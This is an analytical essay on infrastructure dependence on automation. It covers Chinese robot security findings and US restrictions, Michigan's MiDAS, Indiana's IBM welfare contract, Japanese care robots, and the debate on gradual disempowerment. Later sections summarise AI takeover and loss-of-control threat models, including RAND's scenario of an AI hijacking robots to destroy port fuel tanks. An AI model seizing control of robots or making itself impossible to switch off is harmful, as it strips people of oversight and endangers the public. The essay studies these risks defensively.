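Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* summarises research on weaknesses in legged and humanoid robots already on sale. Researchers showed that outsiders could take control of several models from Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, and that an attack on one robot could spread to others nearby. They also found an undocumented means of remote access in an older four-legged model, and a humanoid that regularly sent sensor data to outside servers without its operator's knowledge. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it benefits when companies worry about these weaknesses, but other researchers found them.

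In a substation, data of this kind could include images of the equipment and a map of the site. A hijacked robot might also give an attacker a way into the utility's network, or damage something by moving where it shouldn't. Switching off the robots would do less harm. Power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, are a more direct danger because switching off many at once could cause a blackout. The FCC restricted new foreign-made inverters on 28 July 2026, the same day it restricted robots.

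The findings don't establish that Chinese robots are less secure than others, because most concern one company and Recorded Future gives no comparable tests of American models. Some of the weaknesses could also be the result of careless engineering rather than deliberate. Recorded Future treats this difference as unimportant, which is right for an operator whose robot an attacker has taken over. But it matters for policy, because a ban based on where a robot was made reduces a foreign government's opportunity to exploit the maker but leaves carelessly designed American robots on sale.

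Recorded Future advises companies to plan how they would keep working if they had to take a whole fleet out of service, and to estimate the cost. A shared security flaw can disable every robot of one model at once, just as one faulty flight plan stopped both of NATS's processors. A government ban can also take a whole fleet out of service, so a utility could use one contingency plan for both.

### Restrictions on Chinese robots

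The FCC's July rule bars approval of new foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged machines, whatever the maker's nationality. As with drones, it does not affect robots already in use or models already approved. Unitree told investors that its main products could stay on sale in the United States but that future ones might not (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

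That protection may not last. The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, a Reuters report, notes that the FCC can withdraw earlier approvals. Drones got the same assurance in December 2025, and by July the FCC was proposing to take some approved models off the market. A utility that buys an approved Chinese robot today should plan for the possibility that it can't buy another.

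Other foreign makers have an easier route. In September the FCC exempted robots from Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawnmowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots. Applicants must have a plan to move production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies, including one from South Korea.

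As of November, permanent rules for equipment with existing approval were still pending, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The FCC had just granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a robot already on the market. Even when a robot is permitted, its maker can need a waiver to substitute a part.

The FCC's rule doesn't limit what federal agencies themselves may buy. Several bills in Congress would do that or go further:

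| Proposal in 2026 | What it would restrict | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase and use of ground robots made by adversaries such as China | Senators announced it in March |
| GUARD Act | Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots, after a security review | A House subcommittee held a hearing in July |
| Section 163 of the annual defence bill | Military purchase, leasing and use of humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran | The House passed the bill in July |

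Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) describes the Senate proposal, and Prokerala's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) covers the hearing. Chen (2026) reports the vote on the defence bill in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* reports that Section 163 of the bill does not restrict ordinary commercial sales. The FCC's rule therefore matters more to a private utility than the defence bill does.

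### Acting early or waiting for equals

Supporters of restriction want to act before dependence forms. A Hudson Institute report on embodied AI argues that Western governments recognised the danger of Huawei's telecoms equipment only after the company dominated the industry, and that DJI has reached a similar position in drones. Robotics is still young enough to avoid this. Arthur's model of lock-in supports acting early, because a country with a few hundred foreign robots can change course far more cheaply than one with a hundred thousand. Supporters also worry that China could use its control over the supply of robots or their parts to win concessions, as it has already done with rare earth minerals.

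The evidence of actual spying is weaker. The Florida official in charge of the ban cited federal decisions against DJI but couldn't explain to senators how the drones would send secrets to China. DroneXL lists three reviews, from 2020, 2021 and 2024, that found no evidence of malicious code or of DJI drones sending data to China. Those reviews can't settle the matter, because a later update could change what a drone does. An update could also change an American drone, but its maker doesn't answer to the Chinese government.

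A regulator could also set requirements for the machine itself. Florida's rule included some, such as encryption and storing data in the continental United States, according to Route Fifty's *State grounds Chinese-made drones over security concerns* (2023). Requirements like these would let a police force keep a drone that never connects to its network, but they would not help if China stopped exporting batteries.

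Users object mainly that bans remove working equipment before anything as good exists. One company told the FCC that it supports buying American but not "Buy American by market elimination". Florida's experience supports this objection, because its agencies lost night flights and urgent searches while the suspected harm remained unproven. The objection is weaker against a ban on new robots, since few American utilities would have to withdraw anything. The effects of such a ban are harder to see, but utilities may wait longer for useful robots or pay more for them, and Chinese analysts told Global Times that restrictions could slow American robotics research. A protected market might give American makers the money to catch up, or it might let them charge more for worse machines. In Florida, the senator who opposed the ban complained that American makers had doubled their prices within months.

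A utility can reduce its risk before this argument is settled by buying robots from two makers. In the earlier example, the utility needs 60 inspections a month, and its three remaining inspectors can do 45. If all the robots come from one maker and a ban or security flaw takes them out of service, the utility falls 15 inspections short. If two makers' robots cover 30 substations each, the inspectors can cover for either one. The utility would pay for two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training. It would also have to check that the two robots don't share software, critical parts or a country of origin, or it could lose both at once.

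## Benefits and care: Michigan, Indiana and Japan

Florida's police could still search on foot after they gave up their drones, but an agency that automates benefit claims may have nobody left to decide them by hand. A care home that replaces carers with robots could have the same problem. Michigan used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud and took years to correct its mistakes. Indiana handed welfare applications to a group of companies led by IBM, then brought back local caseworkers within three years. Most Japanese care homes were slow to take up robots, and some that bought them soon put them away. Only the Japanese case involved embodied machines, so the two American cases are better evidence about staffing and what it takes to return to human staff than about how robots fail.

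### How MiDAS reached a finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in late 2013. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", because it followed decision trees that the agency had written. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a case could go from suspicion to seized wages in five steps, without anyone looking at it:

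1. The software compared employers' wage records with claimants' reports and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, allowing 10 days for an answer online or 14 by post.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also indicated that any mistake was unintentional.
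4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

A lawyer for claimants told Bridge Magazine that one form asked people why they thought they were entitled to benefits, and that the answer "I needed the money" led straight to a finding of fraud.

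Silence was an even worse guide to intent. The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work, and it used MiDAS to examine claims as old as 2007. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff in the federal case, never answered hers and later faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits. (She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.)

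The agency also averaged people's wages over the quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in one quarter before he was laid off and nothing for the rest of it. Over 13 weeks, that averaged $724 a week, including the weeks when he had no work. The averaging was policy rather than a programming error. CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had recommended it when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

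CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed. An examiner would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software, so agreeing with it would have been easier. The agency made most of its fraud findings without even this review.

### How many findings were wrong

Michigan's fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 25,472 in 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known estimate of how many were wrong, 93%, from a first review of only some of the cases. The state's unemployment agency finished a fuller review in August 2017, which left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The results in the table come from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the last row, which combines the first two.

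| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that human investigators caught many errors, though they may also have received stronger cases. But 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The court's description of the process suggests one explanation, that staff could make findings with the same decision trees as the software. Staff who had to treat an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty would make the same mistake as the software.

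Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid. The agency maintained that this was true in most of the reversed cases, but that these people had not intended to cheat. If so, MiDAS, which had no way to determine intent, often identified overpayments correctly but wrongly classified them as fraud.

That account is hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier figures. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported on 6,872 reversals and attributed 72% of them to wage averaging, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Averaging can make an honest claimant like Grifka look overpaid when he was not. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often didn't, so in many of the reversed cases nobody may know whether the claimant was overpaid.

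Judges were more critical of the fraud findings than the agency's reviewers were, upholding only 8% of those that reached them, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% include cases that judges changed or sent back. The 8% figure can't be applied to all the findings, because people with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal.

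### Did the job cuts slow correction?

About a year before MiDAS started, the agency cut 432 jobs, 255 of them permanent and 177 temporary, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (2012). WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012) put the total staff at about 1,200, but Job Market Monitor's *Michigan* (2012) put it at just under 2,000, so the agency lost between a fifth and just over a third of its staff.

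Bridge Magazine concluded that the computer had essentially replaced the laid-off workers. The state attributed the layoffs to a drop in federal funding as the number of claims halved after 2009. This is credible, because CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reported that about half of American states faced similar cuts. But Michigan had signed the contract for the new software in August 2011, so managers knew automation was coming when they cut the jobs, and may have counted on it.

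In August 2012, before the permanent staff left, the agency was already answering less than 10% of the more than a million calls it received, according to Cournoyer in *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers*. The state audit found that about 90% of calls went unanswered during a period in 2014. The agency replied that this figure counted repeated attempts, and that half of individual callers got no answer, according to the Michigan House Democrats. The backlog of appeals also began to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS, and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

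So the cuts did not create the shortage, though they left fewer people to handle complaints when fraud findings more than tripled. Two claimants' cases, described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), suggest that delays had other causes too. Grant Bauserman received his notice in December 2014 and objected on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It cleared him on 30 September 2015, almost ten months after the notice and three weeks after he sued. Teddy Broe waited almost 16 months, but he did not object for the first nine because the notices had gone to an online account he no longer used.

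Grifka, by contrast, could speak to agency staff, but none of them corrected a mistake that was plain from his documents. He took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the Lansing office three times and spoke to three employees, who told him to fill in more paperwork that somebody might look at.

The agency made about 67,700 findings in 22 months, counting those settled on appeal, or some 3,100 a month. If a proper check took two hours and each employee had 150 working hours a month, roughly 41 people could have checked every finding, less than a tenth of the number of jobs the agency had cut. Losing staff probably slowed corrections, but the decision to issue findings unchecked, under rules that staff also had to follow, seems to have mattered more. A comparison with states that cut staff at the same time without automating their fraud findings would test this better.

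### Eleven years to replace the system

The agency stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. It could still pay benefits without the automatic findings, so the service did not depend on this part of MiDAS. Compensating claimants took far longer. Two years later, the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million. The state agreed in October 2022 to settle a class action for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and a court approved the deal in January 2024. That July, the agency was still collecting signed forms from claimants before it could pay them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

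The rest of MiDAS stayed in use because claims and payments ran on it. In 2022 the state chose the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement, at a cost of more than $78 million over ten years, and expected it in 2025 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2022). The part for unemployment taxes opened in February 2026, and the part for benefits on 9 November. Michigan had switched off the dangerous function eleven years earlier but was locked in to the platform around it, much as NATS was to its flight data system. A utility could become locked in to substation robots in the same way. If it keeps the software for operating switches separate from the software for patrols, it can withdraw one without losing the other.

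The new platform, MiUI, is also an example of AI entering benefit administration. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA services, including MIWAM, will be unavailable Feb. 19-22* (2026) lists resources that appear to include a new AI tool. The agency's director, Jason Palmer, also says the platform improves fraud prevention. Neither statement indicates that AI decides claims, and Michigan law now forbids finding fraud based only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

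Claimants can manage without the AI tool because local offices still help them in person, but they can't easily manage without the platform. During the February change, the agency closed its website, offices and phone lines together. In November the old website was down for a week, and people who needed to file a claim had to wait, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. Palmer promised that nobody would lose out by filing late. He added that some people might still get a notice saying they were late, so this time the agency had staff ready to correct the wrong notices.

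### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Indiana automated more of its benefits service than Michigan did and abandoned the automation sooner. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how it decided who could receive food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other welfare benefits. IBM was to provide central call centres, a website for applicants and electronic files, according to iTnews' *IBM facing $159m bill over botched govt project*.

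eWeek reported that the new system ended face-to-face meetings and divided the work by task rather than by case. Under a case-based system, one worker follows a family's application and knows what is missing from it. When the work is divided by task, one person may check an applicant's identity and another her income, and neither has to notice that the application has stalled. This makes staff easier to replace, but a family who calls for help may reach someone who has never seen their file.

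The system had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties when the state ended the contract. By then, the programme had suffered from unanswered calls, late decisions, data errors and high staff turnover, according to Midpage (2016). The recession made these problems worse by increasing the number of applicants, and the state had also added disaster relief and a new health plan to the workload. Less of the work was automated than planned. The programme fell back on caseworkers and remained slower than the contract required, according to JD Supra.

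IBM argued that it had worked diligently to turn round a system that Indiana's governor had described as one of the worst in the country. In 2012, the first judge to hear the case blamed both sides: "Neither party deserves to win this case" (Law360, *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract*, 2012). If the old service was that bad, bringing back caseworkers did not guarantee a good one, though applicants would at least have somebody to see.

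### What it cost Indiana to go back

IBM agreed to a plan to correct the problems in July 2009. Three months later, the state ended the contract and adopted what it called a hybrid system, which brought back local teams and more personal contact. A state appeals court later found the hybrid "essentially the same" as the approach IBM had contracted to deliver.

Both sides sued. The trial lasted six weeks and heard 92 witnesses, according to Law360's *Indiana V. IBM* (2014), and it settled very little.

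| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The trial judge finds no serious enough breach by IBM, and orders Indiana to pay it $52 million in total |
| 2016 | Indiana's Supreme Court rules that IBM did break the contract, but that the state still owes it about $50 million for fees and equipment |
| 2017 | A second judge awards Indiana $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what it owes IBM |
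| 2019 | The Supreme Court upholds $125 million in direct damages |

The amounts for 2016 and 2017 come from Barnes & Thornburg (2017), the law firm that represented Indiana. Fortune (2017) also puts the sum owed to IBM at nearly $50 million. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2019) summarizes the 2019 decision.

The direct damages roughly indicate the switching cost and come to about a tenth of the contract's price. They may overstate it. One Supreme Court judge, dissenting in part, pointed out that the hybrid was the more expensive system. If it was also better than the system Indiana had ordered, IBM was paying for an improvement as well as a repair. The damages also leave out the delay. Indiana had to pay for the change in 2009 and was still in court ten years later, which a poorer government might not have been able to afford.

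Indiana could return to its old way of working partly because the new system was never fully rolled out. IBM introduced it region by region, and 33 counties had not yet changed over. The others had used it for less than three years, so most experienced caseworkers had not retired or forgotten the rules. If the system had run for the full ten years in all 92 counties, the state might have had to train a new workforce before it could offer anyone a meeting. A utility that introduces robots one district at a time gets the same protection, as long as it doesn't cut its crews everywhere in the first year.

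### A Japanese care home tries three robots

Japan has a large and growing shortage of care workers, and its government and robot makers have promoted robots as a remedy for years. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months studying the use of robots in a home for older people. He told the Association for Anthropology, Gerontology, and the Life Course's *Relatives and Robots* that he watched how staff worked before the robots came, how they used them and what happened after the robots left.

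The home tried three robots. Hug lifted residents, Paro was a robotic seal that responded to touch and sound, and Pepper was a humanoid that helped with recreation. Lifting was the most promising use, since staff lifted some residents eight times a day and most of the staff had back pain. But the home's director decided that none of the robots saved enough labour. Looking after them added to the staff's work.

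A lifting robot can protect carers' backs but take up more of their time. Suppose fetching the robot and fastening it round a resident takes two minutes longer than lifting her by hand. At eight lifts a day, that adds 16 minutes per resident, or more than five hours a day for 20 residents. A home that is already short of staff can't spare that time, even if its carers would have fewer injuries in the long run.

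Wright's method shows well why staff gave up on the robots, but a study of one home can't show how common this was. National figures suggest it was not unusual. In MIT Technology Review (2023), Wright cites a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 elder-care institutions, only about 10% of which had introduced any care robot. In a 2021 study of 444 people who provided care at home, 2% had experience with one. He also mentions some evidence that institutions often use a robot briefly and then lock it in a cupboard.

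Other studies are more favourable. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) describes research linking robots to more jobs in some services and to fewer problems with staff turnover in long-term care. Experience Life reports a study by Lee in which about 26% of Japanese nursing homes had robots that help residents move, and homes with robots tended to have more staff. The 26% figure does not prove that use has grown since 2019, because the earlier survey may have covered other kinds of institution. Well-run homes may also find it easier both to keep staff and to afford robots, which could explain the link with staffing.

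Wright and Lee may both be right, because they studied different machines. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which alert carers when a resident is about to fall out of bed. Staff don't have to move these robots between rooms or stand beside them while they work. Inspection robots will probably also differ in how much attention they need from staff, and operators are unlikely to keep using one that has to be escorted around a substation.

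### Why Japanese homes did not become dependent

In the home Wright studied, the staff kept doing the work by hand, so their skills were unlikely to decay and they could still manage without the robots. If Lee's finding holds more widely, homes with robots have not been cutting their staff either. In *Robots vs migrants?*, Wright (2019) draws on the same fieldwork to challenge the assumption that Japan must choose between robots and migrant carers.

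Whether a failing machine stayed in use depended on who suffered from its failures. The robots' shortcomings do not fully explain why Japanese carers did not depend on them, since MiDAS was wrong most of the time and Michigan still used it to accuse people for almost two years. A Japanese carer who found a robot tiresome could put it aside and lift the resident herself. Michigan's claimants could lose a quarter of their pay because of MiDAS but could not switch it off, and the managers who could switch it off did not bear that loss. Indiana's officials were in between. The failures hurt applicants first, but the federal government, which helps pay for welfare, soon demanded corrections. Electricity customers and driverless taxi passengers are in much the same position as Michigan's claimants, since somebody else decides whether the machine stays.

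Dependence could still develop in Japanese care, most likely starting with monitoring robots, because they work well. Suppose a home has 60 residents and three night carers, who can each check 20 people an hour. With sensors on every bed, one carer might manage all 60, and a home that can't recruit would be tempted to leave the other two posts empty. If the sensors then failed, the remaining carer could check only 20 residents in the next hour, leaving 40 unchecked.

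## Does dependence across sectors add up to a loss of human control?

A care home whose sensors fail can borrow staff from a hospital, and relatives can complain to a regulator if the home doesn't. Both options may disappear if the hospital and the regulator have also handed their work to machines. Some researchers fear that people would then lose the ability to run particular services by hand, and could also lose their influence over how those services, and society as a whole, treat them.

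### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever seizes power and AI improves only step by step. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the institutions need their work and cooperation.
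3. If AI does the work instead, institutions will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If these losses build up together, people could become permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

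Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They point to governments that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also find its citizens easier to ignore. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

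The third claim depends on a prediction about jobs. When looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. If this prediction is wrong, institutions will continue to need people, and most of the later steps in the argument will no longer be convincing.

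To illustrate the fifth claim, suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. The payments replace people's wages, but they also make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. A policy meant to fix an economic problem has then reduced people's influence over the government.

In the milder version of this outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In the severe version, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and markets stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. The severe version is the paper's most direct reference to infrastructure and one of its most speculative. It treats the neglect of infrastructure as a result of people's lost influence, not a cause.

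### What infrastructure adds to the argument

Infrastructure is most relevant to the claims that institutions will need people less and that a loss of human control in one institution will spread to others. Line workers can threaten to strike, and a control-room operator can refuse an order to cut off a rebellious district. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about police and soldiers, whose possible refusal limits what a government can do. A grid run entirely by machines would remove the limit that grid workers impose.

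Keeping human workers as a fallback would not fully restore human control. Suppose a utility automates its repairs but keeps 100 line workers on standby and gives them regular practice. The workers can take over if the machines fail. But if they strike on an ordinary day, the machines keep making repairs and the power stays on, so the workers have lost most of their bargaining power.

This part of the argument depends on robots, because software alone leaves a lot of physical work to people. The IEA found that current AI does little to reduce demand for electricians and line workers. A government that needs these workers to keep the power on can't ignore them entirely. Perlo and colleagues suggest that robots controlled by AI with human-level general abilities could do all physical labour. The robots in Dongguan, which failed to open cabinet doors, are far from able to do that.

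Human capacity could fall well before such robots exist. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect a job to disappear, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the skills for it. Suppose training as a line worker costs an apprentice $60,000 in lost earnings and then raises her pay by $6,000 a year, so she needs ten years in the job to break even. If she expects robots to take over in eight, she will probably train for something else, even if the robots are actually twenty years away. State Grid's robot targets could deter recruits in this way whether or not the company meets them. That is a guess, but data on apprenticeship applications would help to test it.

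Dependence can also add up more immediately, when several services fail at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes failures that share a cause from failures that spread from one service to the next. A shared cause can make joint failures far more common. Suppose the power and telephone networks each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both networks will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each network's failures come from a fault in an AI model that both use, both networks will be down on the same day almost twice a year.

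Even a week without power or telephones would not be a permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) links the two dangers, describing how many small disruptions could weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. But a catastrophe might also lead people to rebuild their manual fallbacks. Ukraine's grid operators, for example, have had good reason to preserve theirs.

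### When nobody can afford to switch the system off

Sienicki and Sienicki also make a narrower point that is easier to test. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access needed to switch off an AI system, but be unable to use either because it has no other way to provide the service.

Suppose a regulator learns of a fault in a grid's control system that has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $50 million. The regulator can order the system shut down while engineers repair it, but every 10% of normal service that the manual fallback can't supply costs $20 million.

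| Share of normal service the fallback can supply | Cost of switching off | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $120 million | Leave the system on |
| 75% | $50 million | Either |
| 90% | $20 million | Switch it off |

The regulator has the same legal power in all three cases, but using it is sensible only when the fallback is good enough. If crews retire and the fallback shrinks from 90% to 40%, the regulator loses most of its practical control even though the law hasn't changed.

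Michigan could switch off MiDAS's fraud findings long before it could replace the parts of the system that paid benefits. Waymo could suspend its taxis partly because San Francisco could manage without them for a night.

Switching off one system may also fail to end the harm. Other copies may still be running, or people may already have acted on its output. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want an organisation to be able to find the source of a problem and isolate it while essential services continue. To keep delegation reversible, they recommend that organisations and governments preserve:

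- people with the expertise to do the work
- independent infrastructure and fallback systems
- procedures for changing over, tested in advance
- decision rights that let people challenge what the AI does
- institutions that can revise or withdraw the authority they have delegated

The first three would help keep *n* × *r*, the amount of work people can do by hand, above the minimum and help shorten the time they need to take over. The last two matter because skilled crews are little use if nobody has the authority to tell them to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki don't say how many experts an organisation needs or how often it should test the changeover. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely any of its scenarios is, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that catastrophe is coming.

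### Robots and the case for acting early

In their research on embodied AI, Perlo and colleagues mention dependence only briefly. Under economic risks, they discuss lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. They expect employers with robots to rely less on workers and become less responsive to workers' needs, which is close to Kulveit and colleagues' third claim. Perlo and colleagues also expect consumers to become dependent on the robots' owners.

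Under social risks, they warn of emotional dependence on robots and the loss of abilities that people hand over to machines. Their example is satellite navigation, which can weaken people's ability to find their way. Their list of risks omits the case of a utility that can no longer run its service without robots, which would combine the loss of skill with the dependence on owners.

Perlo and colleagues also reviewed American, British and European policies on conventional robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. They found that these policies at least partly cover physical accidents but seriously lack rules on lost jobs, concentrated power and wider changes to society. Dependence is probably poorly covered too, because a robot can pass every safety test and still leave its owner unable to work without it.

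*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, is mainly about attacks. It warns that a hostile state or an AI system could take over millions of robots through a software update or a hack. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones blow up fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads to emergency crews. The paper adds that there might then be too few trained people to make repairs, if robots had already taken over much of that work. Having people who can step in is therefore part of the defence against an attack, as it was in Ukraine in 2015.

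Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act before robots are widespread, while designs and standards are still easy to change. Once millions of robots are in use, owners will have built their habits and expectations around them. Arthur's model of lock-in supports acting early, but early rules could also lock in the wrong standard, because nobody yet knows which robots utilities will come to depend on. Vermeer and colleagues also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think few restrictions, if any, would be free of economic cost.

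One of their proposals, made for security reasons, could also help preserve human skills. They prefer specialised robots to general-purpose ones because a hijacked robot that can do only one job can do less damage. A utility whose robots only read gauges would still need people to open cabinets and repair switches, though it would save less labour.

They also want a dedicated authority for robots and cite the FAA as a precedent. The FAA has helped make flying very safe, but many of its own air traffic control systems are old and hard to replace. An early regulator can therefore reduce accidents without preventing lock-in.

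### The case that society will adapt

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to adapt as they do so.

Some evidence supports them, such as the slow uptake of robots in Japanese care homes and in the harder jobs on China's power grid. Michigan's fraud software is a counterexample. Software spreads faster than robots because an agency can install it everywhere at once.

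Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that change will be fast, which also weakens the objection that adoption is slow. A utility may be less likely to notice the danger if it loses two inspectors a year to retirement than if it dismisses twenty in a day. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to train replacements or keep an alternative working.

A stronger objection is that societies have long depended on machines that do work few or no people could do by hand. Protective relays, for example, have not taken control of the grid away from people, because engineers still set and test them. People can therefore depend on a machine and keep control, as long as they still decide what it is for and can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that relays never took over anyone's judgement, while AI may also choose the settings and run the tests. The comparison is reassuring about narrow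 machines but is weak evidence about a system that also does the engineers' job.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) replies to Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that it leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise, so society in the scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

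Some automation has met opposition. Perlo and colleagues mention an American dockworkers' union that successfully challenged port automation. California has tightened its rules for driverless cars. People can also organise to keep a technology, as when police officers in Florida complained to the state senate about losing their drones.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, though Jedlička is right that they say little about how it might succeed. They argue that people might not notice what was happening and stop it, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Firms and countries that held back would also fall behind those that did not. The dockworkers' victory fits their argument as well as his, since a dock strike works only while ports need dockworkers.

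Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The apprentice who avoids line work because she expects robots to do it is a small example. If enough people make her choice, the utility will have to buy robots whether or not they work well.

Sienicki and Sienicki address the more optimistic claim that institutions will adapt. They agree that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed standards and regulators to manage their dangers, but argue that this record can't establish whether institutions will adapt quickly enough in a particular case. Safeguards can improve every year and still fall behind the systems they are meant to control.

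### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree first about how far AI will replace human work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, institutions will need people for a long time. The two sides disagree more deeply about what happens if AI eventually does most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues think people would then have too little leverage to reverse a bad decision. Jedlička expects people to fight back, with results that nobody can forecast by extending current trends.

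So far, people have usually been able to reverse such decisions, at least in part, as Michigan and Indiana did. Courts, auditors, journalists and the federal government helped force these corrections, and people did most of the work in those institutions. The cases are therefore good evidence that human institutions can correct an automated one. But they don't test the claim that losses of control spread, because that claim is about what happens after the correcting institutions have automated too.

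Several observations over the next ten years would help to decide between the two views:

| What to observe | Result that would favour Kulveit and colleagues | Result that would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to withdraw a harmful system | It grows as services automate more | It stays the same or shrinks |
| Strikes at automated ports and utilities | They stop winning concessions | They still win them |
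| Drills with the automation switched off | Staff can supply less of the service each year | Staff can supply as much as before |
| Work for people whose jobs AI takes over | Few new jobs appear | They move into repair, supervision or other work |

No single result would be decisive, since a result could have other causes. New labour laws could make strikes ineffective, for instance, and withdrawal could take longer because newer systems are larger. The drills would be the easiest to interpret, because a utility can run the same one every year and compare the results.

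Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value companies lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without the rule may grow richer. By that reasoning, a requirement to keep trained standby crews should last longer than a ban on automation, because a utility could comply and still use its robots every day.

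## Rules that require a human fallback

A rule that made utilities keep trained standby crews would have few precedents in AI law. Existing AI rules mostly give people the authority to override a system's decisions or switch it off, but they don't require anyone to show that the service can run afterwards. An operator can have a stop button and the legal right to press it, but not know how to run the plant once the system has stopped. Older rules for power grids and nuclear plants demand more, because they require people to be tested at set intervals.

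### Advice from nine agencies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They warn that operators who depend on AI may miss a danger because the AI missed it, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand or without the AI's help.

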